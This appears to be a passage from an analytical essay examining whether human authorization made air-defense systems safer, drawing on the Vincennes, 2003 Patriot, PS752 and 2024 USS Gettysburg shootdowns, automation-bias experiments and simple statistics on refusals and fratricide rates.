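The answer depends on which task is automated. Automatic checks could probably have exposed the false reports on the Vincennes and the misaligned display near Tehran. But more software like the software that misclassified the Tornado would have repeated the mistake. A less automatic launch would have left the decision to fire on the F/A-18 with the tactical director, who thought it was still his.

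According to *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022), whether a weapon works more safely with a person approving each target is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between weapons. Nobody can rerun these engagements, so the comparisons below rest on what investigators learned about the equipment.

### What the Vincennes's computers could tell

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers, which correctly recorded the airliner's altitude and transponder code. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, claiming that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. But according to the investigation, Aegis recorded measurements and did not identify the type of aircraft.

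Those measurements did not settle whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigators, the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, and the Airbus reached about 385. Its Mode III reply could have come from either kind of aircraft. The climb was better evidence, but it showed only that the aircraft was not diving to attack. Carlson, on the Sides, knew about the climb and still believed he was watching an F-14. Accurate data might therefore have saved the airliner even if no one had identified it, but only if Rogers had drawn the same conclusion from the climb as Carlson did.

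If Aegis had been firing by itself, whether it spared the airliner would have depended on its rules. Davidovic explains that commanders control Aegis by choosing "doctrines", which allow more or less automatic action against different threats. A doctrine of firing at any "assumed enemy" that flew straight at the ship would have destroyed the Airbus, perhaps earlier than Rogers did. If the doctrine had also required the target to be descending, Aegis would have spared the Airbus, but it would also have failed to fire at a real attacker that stayed level.

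The case for more modest automation is stronger. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the IFF range gate follow the selected track, which would probably have kept the stray military reply from being attributed to the Airbus. The main computer had never matched such a reply to this track, so it already had the information needed to flag the "F-14" label as doubtful.

Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up. Crowe thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The word "ascending" next to the track would have contradicted the coordinator's shouts. But the air warfare officer had the correct altitude on his own console and did not check it, so he might have missed the label too. An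 alarm would have been harder to miss, though it would have competed with a gun battle for Rogers's attention.

### Would a more automatic Patriot have spared the Tornado?

More automation would almost certainly not have prevented this Patriot shootdown. The lieutenant approved what the computer already indicated, so a fully automatic Patriot would have fired at the same track, possibly before she had finished asking other units about it.

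Hawley calls this problem "brittleness", meaning that automated systems tend to break down in unusual situations. He wrote in his 2007 review that the Patriot's developers kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, including more artificial intelligence and ways to recognize aircraft that do not answer IFF. Meanwhile, the system and its crew together remained unreliable at identifying tracks. The narrower criteria that the RAF board wanted would have helped, but they would have improved the software without giving it a bigger role.

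Less automation would also have carried a risk. Without the missile symbol, the lieutenant would have had no reason to fire, since her battery had no assigned role against aircraft. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, she would have had about a minute to recognize it herself from its speed and path.

A different kind of automation could have made it safer for the lieutenant to wait. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, argues that an uncrewed system can hold fire and get a better look at a possible threat, because its loss would cost no lives. The lieutenant fired to protect her battery, but if she had been operating it from a safe distance, waiting would have risked only equipment. The RAF board believed that a delay would have led the computer to reclassify the jet. Remote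 operation would have done less to protect the F/A-18, because the supposed ballistic missile was also threatening troops the battery was defending.

Less automation would have helped in the F/A-18 case because, in semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have fired them. The director might still have fired, since two batteries were reporting a missile, but he would have had to decide to. A warning could have served a similar purpose without slowing the defense much. The system had a missile track and was set to fire at it automatically, so it could have warned the director that making a launcher ready would fire it, which he had not realized.

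### Could a machine have caught the Tor-M1's misalignment?

In the PS752 shootdown, the crew made the original mistake by leaving the Tor-M1 misaligned, and the equipment displayed the result. According to *Operator Action #1*, a chapter of the Canadian government's report, an operator properly using a Tor-M1 in good condition should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. The Canadian team also thought that someone should have detected the misalignment.

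A computer could have done this by comparing the radar's direction for an airliner with the airliner's position on civilian radar. An error of more than 100 degrees would be hard to mistake for noise. The check could have worked even if the unit was on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off, as Iran says, because a computer could have made the comparison when PS752 first appeared. A person would probably have needed to see earlier flights to notice the pattern.

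The check would have required a data link from Iran's civil-military center to the missile unit. *Command and Control Failures*, another chapter of the Canadian report, says the center had civilian radar data on PS752. The link might have failed that morning, as the operator's message apparently did.

Even a working link would have helped only if the program compared the whole radar picture with the civilian one. If it had searched only the track's displayed position, it would have found no airliner there. An officer at the coordination center could have made the same mistake.

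A simpler safeguard would be a lock that kept the unit from firing until its crew had completed the alignment procedure. It would need no outside data, but it might not stop a crew that had done the procedure wrong, and it would leave the unit defenseless until the procedure was finished.

### Which jobs should go to the machine?

The three investigations support having machines measure, compare sources and warn of contradictions. On the Vincennes and near Tehran, someone had the data that would have exposed the error, and a computer could have compared the sources in a fraction of a second while the crews were busy, frightened or looking at something else.

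Automated comparisons and warnings still need checking. The false missile track in the F/A-18 case was probably a measurement error, and comparing the two batteries' reports would have made it more believable. Many of the airliners crossing the Gulf were presumably late or off the center of their airways, and a crew that heard an alarm for each one would soon ignore the alarms.

The evidence does not settle whether a machine should decide what an ambiguous track is or whether to shoot at it, because a computer did not make either decision with accurate information in any of these cases. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate. A quicker decision would not have made up for the sensors' limits.

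### Automation bias

Hawley blames the Patriot shootdowns partly on automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Kahn and colleagues explain that this bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's bad advice.

The Tornado shootdown looks like an error of commission, since the computer classified a jet as a missile and the lieutenant fired on that basis. But Hawley's description of automation bias as "absolute and unthinking trust" overstates the lieutenant's trust in the computer, because she asked other units whether they could see the missile.

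Kahn and colleagues would blame an organization's decisions, not the operator's bias, when its procedures tell people to trust a machine more than its accuracy deserves. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Hawley similarly warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who in one sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on its cause. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, says the operator approved the Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which would be a clear case of automation bias. In Hawley's more detailed account, the director had not yet decided to fire. He may have trusted the false track too much, but the launch happened because he misunderstood what his order would do.

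Officers on the Vincennes believed one another over the screen, so automation bias is a poor explanation of the shootdown. The air warfare officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to take it. This does not fit either, because Aegis had given no advice to reject, and the officer had not looked at the data and then decided it was wrong.

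Some people trusted the Aegis system too much, but they were mostly not on the ship. Admiral Less and Carlson both deferred to an Aegis cruiser, crediting the system with an identification that a sailor had made.

The Tor-M1 operator relied on his display, which showed the aircraft's direction incorrectly, but he classified the target himself. Iran has not explained what else he could see, so it is unclear whether he trusted the display too much.

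### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Unlike accident investigations, controlled experiments can show how often people follow bad advice. The largest one on identifying military aircraft, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Each participant looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them the recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They had actually randomized whether the advice was right.

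Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

The other effects were small too. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people switch answers 1.7 percentage points more often, and harder pictures raised the rate by 3.5 points. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

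However, changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure also counted both good and bad changes. A separate analysis looked at people with low practice scores who switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of the changes were for the better among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Experience with AI may therefore have helped them judge when to take its advice.

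Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that in May 2025 by giving the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

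| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because the other rows give percentages of all rounds, including those in which following the AI could not have caused that kind of error. The last row also adjusts for differences such as practice scores, age and attitudes to AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

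Kahn and colleagues read the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although they say they looked at rounds in which it disagreed. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice.

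The finding about bad advice holds up better, but it does not show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. They also got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, though the statistical adjustment should account for some of that gap.

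The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched public made almost no distinction. The paper's figures for how often people switched overall are inconsistent, so the ratio is safer to use than the percentages. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets. If real crews behave the same way, the Vincennes officers who believed a sailor may have had much the same problem as the lieutenant who believed a computer.

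### Does a more reliable aid make people less careful?

These experiments varied what people heard about an aid's reliability, but not the reliability itself. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera of studies that did vary it. In those studies, people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

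Improving a classifier like the Patriot's might not reduce mistaken shootdowns if it led operators to trust the system more. Suppose a system misclassifies ten friendly aircraft and its operators catch six of the errors, so four aircraft are shot down. Engineers then halve the errors to five, but operators now trust the system so much that they catch only one. Four aircraft are still shot down, because the share of errors that operators catch has fallen from 60% to 20%. A large enough improvement would still reduce losses, but designers could not assume that operators would go on catching errors at the old rate.

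Davidovic suggests how testing might add to the problem. Developers test a weapon together with its operators and adjust the display until the operators make the right decisions. In her example, testers keep distrusting a correct identification because the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers start to accept the identification. This improves the results as long as the machine is right, but the same change could hide a real school bus.

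None of these figures measures the chance that a real crew would approve a wrong target. The participants had a few seconds to decide, but nobody was in danger, and the cadets received a bonus worth 0.1% of their course grade for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission.

The biggest difference is that participants could look at the aircraft. In the rounds used to measure automation bias, the cadets could check the AI's advice against the shape of the wings and tail. The lieutenant in Kuwait had a symbol on a screen, produced by the same computer whose classification she was supposed to check. The harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, were closer to her situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of that analysis because participants could not verify the answer.

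## Did the changes made after the shootdowns make authorization more reliable?

The changes removed at least one hazard. After 2003 the Army gave the Patriot a control that stops it from firing until an operator consents, which would probably have prevented the accidental launch at the F/A-18. There is much less evidence that crews have become better at recognizing a wrong target. In December 2024 the captain of an American cruiser approved firing missiles at two of the Navy's own jets.

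### What the Navy learned from testing crews

The officers who reviewed the Vincennes shootdown had suggested changes to the equipment, such as showing altitude on the large screens. The Office of Naval Research also sponsored research on the people who used the equipment, through a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who described a training system based on its findings, the program was a response to the Vincennes incident and the earlier attack on the Stark.

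The Stark's crew had been too slow to treat an aircraft as a threat, while the Vincennes's crew had been too quick to do so. Telling captains to hold fire longer would have made a mistake like the Vincennes's less likely, but one like the Stark's more likely. To reduce both risks, crews had to get better at telling attackers from everything else.

TADMUS researchers worked on this with a simulator that imitated the workstations in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people. In one experiment, training significantly affected how well the teams performed, while the level of stress made no clear difference. This fits Dotterway's view that stress was not the main problem on the Vincennes, though it may only mean that stress is hard to create in a laboratory.

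Other TADMUS experiments tested displays. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) put experienced officers through demanding simulations of peacekeeping close to shore, which is roughly what the Vincennes had been doing in the Gulf. They found the existing systems served these officers poorly. The tests did not compare old displays with newer ones, so they cannot show whether the Navy had improved anything since 1988, but any changes it had made by then had not solved the problem.

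The researchers then built a prototype for the captain and the tactical action officer, with six display modules that combined data so the officers did not have to do it in their heads. Morrison and colleagues designed it around two ways people make decisions. In recognition-primed reasoning, a person matches the situation to a familiar pattern. In explanation-based reasoning, a person builds a story that accounts for the evidence.

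The crew of the Vincennes believed an F-14 was attacking and interpreted new evidence to fit that belief. To help Rogers, a display would have had to show him the evidence that didn't fit, for example by listing "climbing", "civilian code" and "no radar signals" next to the F-14 label.

The training and the prototype each improved performance under simulated stress, and the researchers planned a final experiment to test them together. These results are better evidence than an accident report because the researchers could compare crews with and without help. But we cannot tell from simulator scores how often a real crew would catch a false report like the ones that misled Rogers.

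The Navy also had trouble giving crews time to train. McCarthy and colleagues write that budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had shifted the emphasis to training aboard ship. Their own system was a self-paced computer course. Such a course can teach a sailor which facts matter about an unknown aircraft, but it is less clear that it can teach him to interrupt a captain who is mistaken. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes had already recognized that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

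### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that the Patriot is sometimes wrong. He had led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, so he was partly judging his own work, but he did not judge the results generously.

The Army added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught operators to query the system for information that would confirm or contradict its classification of a track. The lieutenant in Kuwait had tried to check, but the result was inconclusive. An operator trained after 2003 should at least know that a check is necessary and where to start. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire along the chain of command.

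The clearest improvement was a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in a 2011 Armed Forces Journal article. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the Patriot engages a track. It has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. A tactical director could presumably use it to ready the launchers and still decide later whether to fire, which is what the officer in the F/A-18 case thought he was doing.

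Weapon Safe would not have saved the Tornado. The lieutenant most likely did consent to that launch, because the computer showed an incoming missile. Giving a decision back to operators helps only if they know enough to make it well, and Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that its design changes kept requiring more training.

Training did not keep pace with the other changes. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Expert instructors used deliberate practice, a method in which trainees work repeatedly on skills they have not mastered, and the results were good. Afterward, units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

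Crews also kept arriving at an advanced training facility without the basic skills to use it. Hawley wrote that becoming competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work, and the Army's personnel system usually reassigned soldiers before then. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said after a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that training had still not become much longer.

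### Giving the decision to the Air Force

Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. From then on, a battery needed specific permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

This rule would probably have saved the Tornado, because the lieutenant could no longer have fired on her own authority. An Air Force controller might also have been a more useful second approver than Admiral Less was for the Vincennes, because a controller may have separate information about where friendly aircraft are. That information would have helped less with the false missile track near Lieutenant White's jet. A controller could have known exactly where White was and still believed that a ballistic missile was coming, unless he could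 independently check whether anyone had launched one.

Asking a controller for permission to fire takes time. Suppose a battery has 90 seconds to fire after a ballistic missile appears on its screen. If the crew takes 30 seconds to assess the track, 20 to reach the controller and 40 to get an answer, it has no time left. These numbers are only an example, but Hawley says that real ballistic missile engagements are often too short for this procedure to be practical, and that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight.

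Patriot batteries did not fire again during that phase of the war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. So the absence of further fratricides doesn't show that Patriot crews or their equipment had become better at identifying targets. A battery that almost never gets permission to fire is unlikely to hit a friendly jet, but it won't protect anyone either. The Air Force had accepted a higher risk of failing to stop an attack, as happened with the Stark, in exchange for a lower risk of a mistaken shootdown like the Vincennes's.

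Another approach is to give the battery the same information as its headquarters. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026), an opinion piece, blames a friendly-fire incident over Kuwait on air defenses that did not share tracks. It argues for the Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which combines data from many radars into one picture and sends it to every unit. A similar network would have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. It might not have helped White, because a network can also send a false track to every unit.

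### Similar errors in later tests

Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still happened when the Army tested new versions of the Patriot's software. They were most common when a test departed from its script and the operators faced a situation they had not seen or trained for.

He gives no figures, so we can't tell whether the errors had become rarer. Testers also deliberately look for failures, and a crew that makes a mistake in a difficult test may still do well in ordinary conditions. But the pattern casts doubt on the kind of training the Army had added. Studying the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns prepares a crew for another descending jet or another false ballistic missile. The next mistake may resemble neither, just as the false ballistic missile did not resemble the Tornado case.

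### Do Aegis crews use automation more carefully?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the Patriot and Aegis communities in its 2024 report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. CSET writes in its summary that organizations can use the same technology differently, depending on their training, doctrine, procedures and certification, and that choices in any of these areas can build in automation bias.

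Aegis doctrines give a captain choices of settings that the Patriot's automatic mode mostly lacked. Attitudes toward automation also differed. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes Aegis officers who treat automation as a way of carrying out their captain's intentions, whereas the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system.

The Navy's approach sounds better, and it puts more of the thinking before the engagement, when there is time for it, but it is hard to say how much it reduces the number of wrong shots. An Aegis cruiser has a senior officer in command and a large team around him, while the Patriot battery in Kuwait had a new second lieutenant and two enlisted soldiers. If Aegis ships make fewer mistakes, their crews could be the reason, although the Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air 655, was also an Aegis ship.

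CSET concedes that mishaps can still happen in an organization that has successfully reduced automation bias. An Aegis cruiser had a mishap in December of the year the report came out.

### The Gettysburg fires on two returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defense for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the warships with it in the Red Sea. The cruiser carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). On the night of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis, an armed group backed by Iran, responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

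In the early hours of 22 December, local time, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming back to land in the Red Sea when the crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook them for cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what both aircrews saw. The two airmen in the first jet assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned toward them, and they ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

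The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Its public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group.

### Why the ship could not recognize its own side's aircraft

IFF and Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft, should both have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Aircraft on Link 16 automatically transmit their identity and position without the pilot having to say anything, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* on the naval history blog Station HYPO.

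Both systems had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, after the carrier had launched its strike. According to the investigation quoted by TWZ, the ship's IFF sometimes displayed old information, sometimes failed to show replies in Mode 5, a secure military mode, and sometimes did not match up with the network through which ships share radar data.

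The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing as the jets returned, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that nobody had told the new watch about the fault. As a result, a missing reply looked like much stronger evidence that an aircraft was not friendly than it was.

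As a made-up example, suppose a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. Suppose also that working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never gets one from a missile.

| State of the IFF equipment | Chance that a track with no reply is friendly |
|---|---|
| Working | 2% |
| Working half the time | 34% |
| Not working | 50% |

A crew that gets no IFF reply and wrongly believes its IFF is working will be almost certain that it is looking at a missile, even though the missing reply is no evidence of that. If the crew is also waiting for a Link 16 message and wrongly believes that Link 16 is reliable, the lack of a message will seem to confirm that the target is a missile.

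Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead had a fault in its radar. Some of the Gettysburg's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This seems to conflict with the investigation, which cited the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16, and with the IFF malfunction that The Aviationist itself describes.

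### Why nobody stopped the captain

The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. As on the Vincennes, this was human authorization in the full sense. Hodges could have refused, and the investigators thought he should have. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

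They also found that Hodges had lost track of what was happening around him and that his team could not help him recover. In the Navy, "forceful backup" means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is making a mistake. According to the findings in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give forceful backup.

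Many sailors on the Gettysburg had little reason to suspect that the tracks were friendly jets, so a failure to challenge the captain does not show a lack of courage. The ship had not taken part in planning the strike, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a planned ten-day group exercise was cut to two days because the Navy was short of a refueling ship. The finding about sufficient information refers to the whole group, so some of those who knew the jets were American may have been on other ships.

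Hodges himself had noticed something wrong with the plan. According to Air Force Times, he was surprised when the carrier switched some of its returning strike jets to defending the group, and he called his superiors to say so. He was right to raise it, but the call evidently did not leave him with a clear idea of which aircraft were still in the air.

### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order

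At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The battle watch captain, who seems to have been on the strike group's staff and not on the cruiser, gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The delay did not cause the loss of the first jet. The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so an order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent even the second shot. The delay mattered more because the ship was also tracking a third friendly aircraft, which it could have fired on but did not.

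An order might not have worked either. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, but he would have had to understand the first one and reach the Gettysburg within that minute. A superior who is listening can sometimes cancel a bad decision, but only if he recognizes the mistake before the crew can fire again.

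### How much the Gettysburg says about the earlier reforms

The two Aegis shootdowns have a good deal in common, although the failures were different.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Airliner | Two U.S. Navy jets |
| What the crew believed | Iranian F-14 | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| IFF problem | An operator probably picked up another aircraft's reply | Faulty equipment, and the watch did not know |
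| Contrary evidence | In the ship's own computers | Available across the strike group |
| Challenge from the crew | One suggestion, apparently not followed up | No effective challenge |
| Superior officer | Agreed to the plan to fire | Did not stop the second shot |

In both cases, a captain with full authority, a sophisticated ship and a trained team approved a shot that the available evidence did not justify, or at least should have made him question. Thirty-six years of experience with Aegis and a newer version of the system did not prevent the later shootdown, and the newer equipment contributed to it by failing to show which aircraft were friendly.

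However, the Gettysburg shootdown is a poor test of whether the training developed after 1988 works, because the crew had missed much of the practice it was supposed to have with the strike group. It is better evidence that the Navy will send ships into combat without that preparation. One shootdown also does not show how Aegis crews usually perform, since more than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in these operations and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times.

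The type of target also made the decision harder. A captain can't wait as long to fire on an anti-ship cruise missile as on an aircraft that might not attack, and the Houthis had been firing such missiles that night. But the Gettysburg was defending a carrier whose jets had to fly toward it to land. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the ship's crew should have expected friendly aircraft to approach from the direction of the enemy.

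### Repairs after the shootdown

The Navy discovered that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships "across the board", not just the Gettysburg or other cruisers, an officer told TWZ. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military accidents like these often begin with a disconnect between the people who write software and those who use it. Its case studies include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that soldiers would leave the computer on that long.

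The Gettysburg case fits this argument fairly well. Sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but information about the failures did not properly reach their superiors, and the Navy fixed the software across the fleet only after the ship had shot down a jet. Better software would have made the crew's lack of training less dangerous, because the jets would have been more likely to appear on the screen as friendly, but the crew would still have needed better training.

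Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame. In his endorsement of the investigation, quoted by Air Force Times, he wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's faulty equipment and its limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were seeing and to support one another better. Fixing the IFF required new software, but the sailors on watch could easily have been told that it was down.

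## How much can a few disasters show about the value of authorization?

A few disasters can show how authorization fails, but they provide very little evidence of how often. When a crew destroys an airliner, investigators examine the case and governments publish reports, but the public never hears about a crew that decides a suspicious track is an airliner and holds its fire. The cases available for study are therefore selected by their outcome.

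A decision about whether to fire can end in four ways, and one of them leaves almost no public trace.

| | Crew fires | Crew holds fire, or fires too late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Usually investigated | Usually no public record |
| Real threat | Counted as a success | Investigated if the attack does damage |

The protective value of authorization depends on the top row. It can be written as

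*V* = 1 − P(approval | wrong target)

where the bar means "given". If a person approves 30 of 100 wrong targets, *V* is 0.7, but the public record would contain most of the 30 and hardly any of the 70. The formula also assumes that the weapon would have fired on all 100 if nobody had been asked. That is reasonable for a Patriot in automatic mode. It is less clear for the Vincennes, where there was no machine decision for Rogers to veto.

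Authorization also has a cost, which depends on the bottom row:

*C* = P(refusal or fatal delay | real threat)

A crew that never fires has a perfect *V* of 1 but also the worst possible *C* of 1, so authorization can't be judged by either number alone. Suppose a campaign involves 20 wrong targets and 10 real attacks, with *V* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1. Authorization then spares ten aircraft and lets one attack through. If the aircraft are two-seat jets, it saves at most 20 lives, and a single missile attack on a ship can kill more people than that. If one of the ten is a full airliner, authorization saves more lives than it loses.

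### Two fratricides in 11 engagements

The best-known statistic about these cases is the Patriot's fratricide rate in Iraq. Hawley counted 11 engagements by U.S. units in 2003, and two of them (18%) were fratricides. That rate prompted Major General Michael Vane, then the commander at Fort Bliss, to request the study that Hawley led.

With only two fratricides in 11 engagements, the exact 95% confidence interval for the fratricide rate runs from about 2% to 52%. A true rate of 2.3% would produce two or more fratricides in 11 engagements about one time in 40, and a true rate of 52% would produce two or fewer about as rarely. The interval is too narrow because it treats the engagements as independent, although the batteries shared software, training and doctrine.

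More data would narrow the interval but would not measure the protective value of authorization. That value depends on the share of wrong targets that crews shot at, whereas the 18% is the share of shots that hit the wrong target. All the made-up histories below would produce the same 18%.

| Wrong targets put to crews | Refused | Fired on | Protective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
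| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 200 | 198 | 2 | 99% |

Nobody has published the number in the first column, so we can't tell from the record whether crews approved everything or caught nearly every mistake.

The 11 engagements also can't be counted as 11 human approvals. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, nobody approved that shot, and the Tornado was the only wrong target that a Patriot crew decided to fire on. Batteries were also in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so crews may not have approved the particular target in some of the nine successes.

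### A different denominator

The Defense Science Board compared the fratricides with the number of friendly aircraft in the sky, which makes the Patriot look much safer.

| Compared with | Number | Rate of fratricide |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | About 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot unit | "In the millions" | About 1 in a million, if there were 2 million |

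The last row is the number of flights multiplied by the roughly 60 Patriot units in the war, or about 2.5 million. This is an upper limit because it assumes every unit could have detected every flight, and many flights must have passed out of range. The board used the figure to argue that, given so many chances, even a very rare failure will eventually destroy a friendly aircraft.

The rate per flight measures the risk to a pilot flying home past a Patriot, while the rate per engagement is more useful to a commander deciding how far to trust a launch. Neither rate measures how good the crews were at refusing to fire. Almost all of the 41,000 flights presumably appeared as friendly or ordinary aircraft, and leaving those alone took no judgment.

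Refusing to fire on aircraft also carried very little risk in that war. Theodore Postol pointed out to the Los Angeles Times that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an airplane. *C* was therefore close to zero for tracks displayed as aircraft. But a flat ban on firing at those tracks would not have saved the Tornado, because the lieutenant saw it as a missile.

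### Aircraft that crews spared

Some refusals become public, usually because somebody wrote a memoir or something else went wrong. In 1982, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward was leading the British task force to the Falkland Islands when his ships tracked a Brazilian airliner, mistaking it for an Argentine spy plane. He averted the shootdown with 20 seconds to spare, according to his obituary, *Sir John 'Sandy' Woodward* (Keleny, 2013).

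This is good evidence that a person with authority can save an airliner at the last moment. But the story involves a famous admiral, and newspapers would be much less likely to report on a petty officer who talked a captain out of the same mistake.

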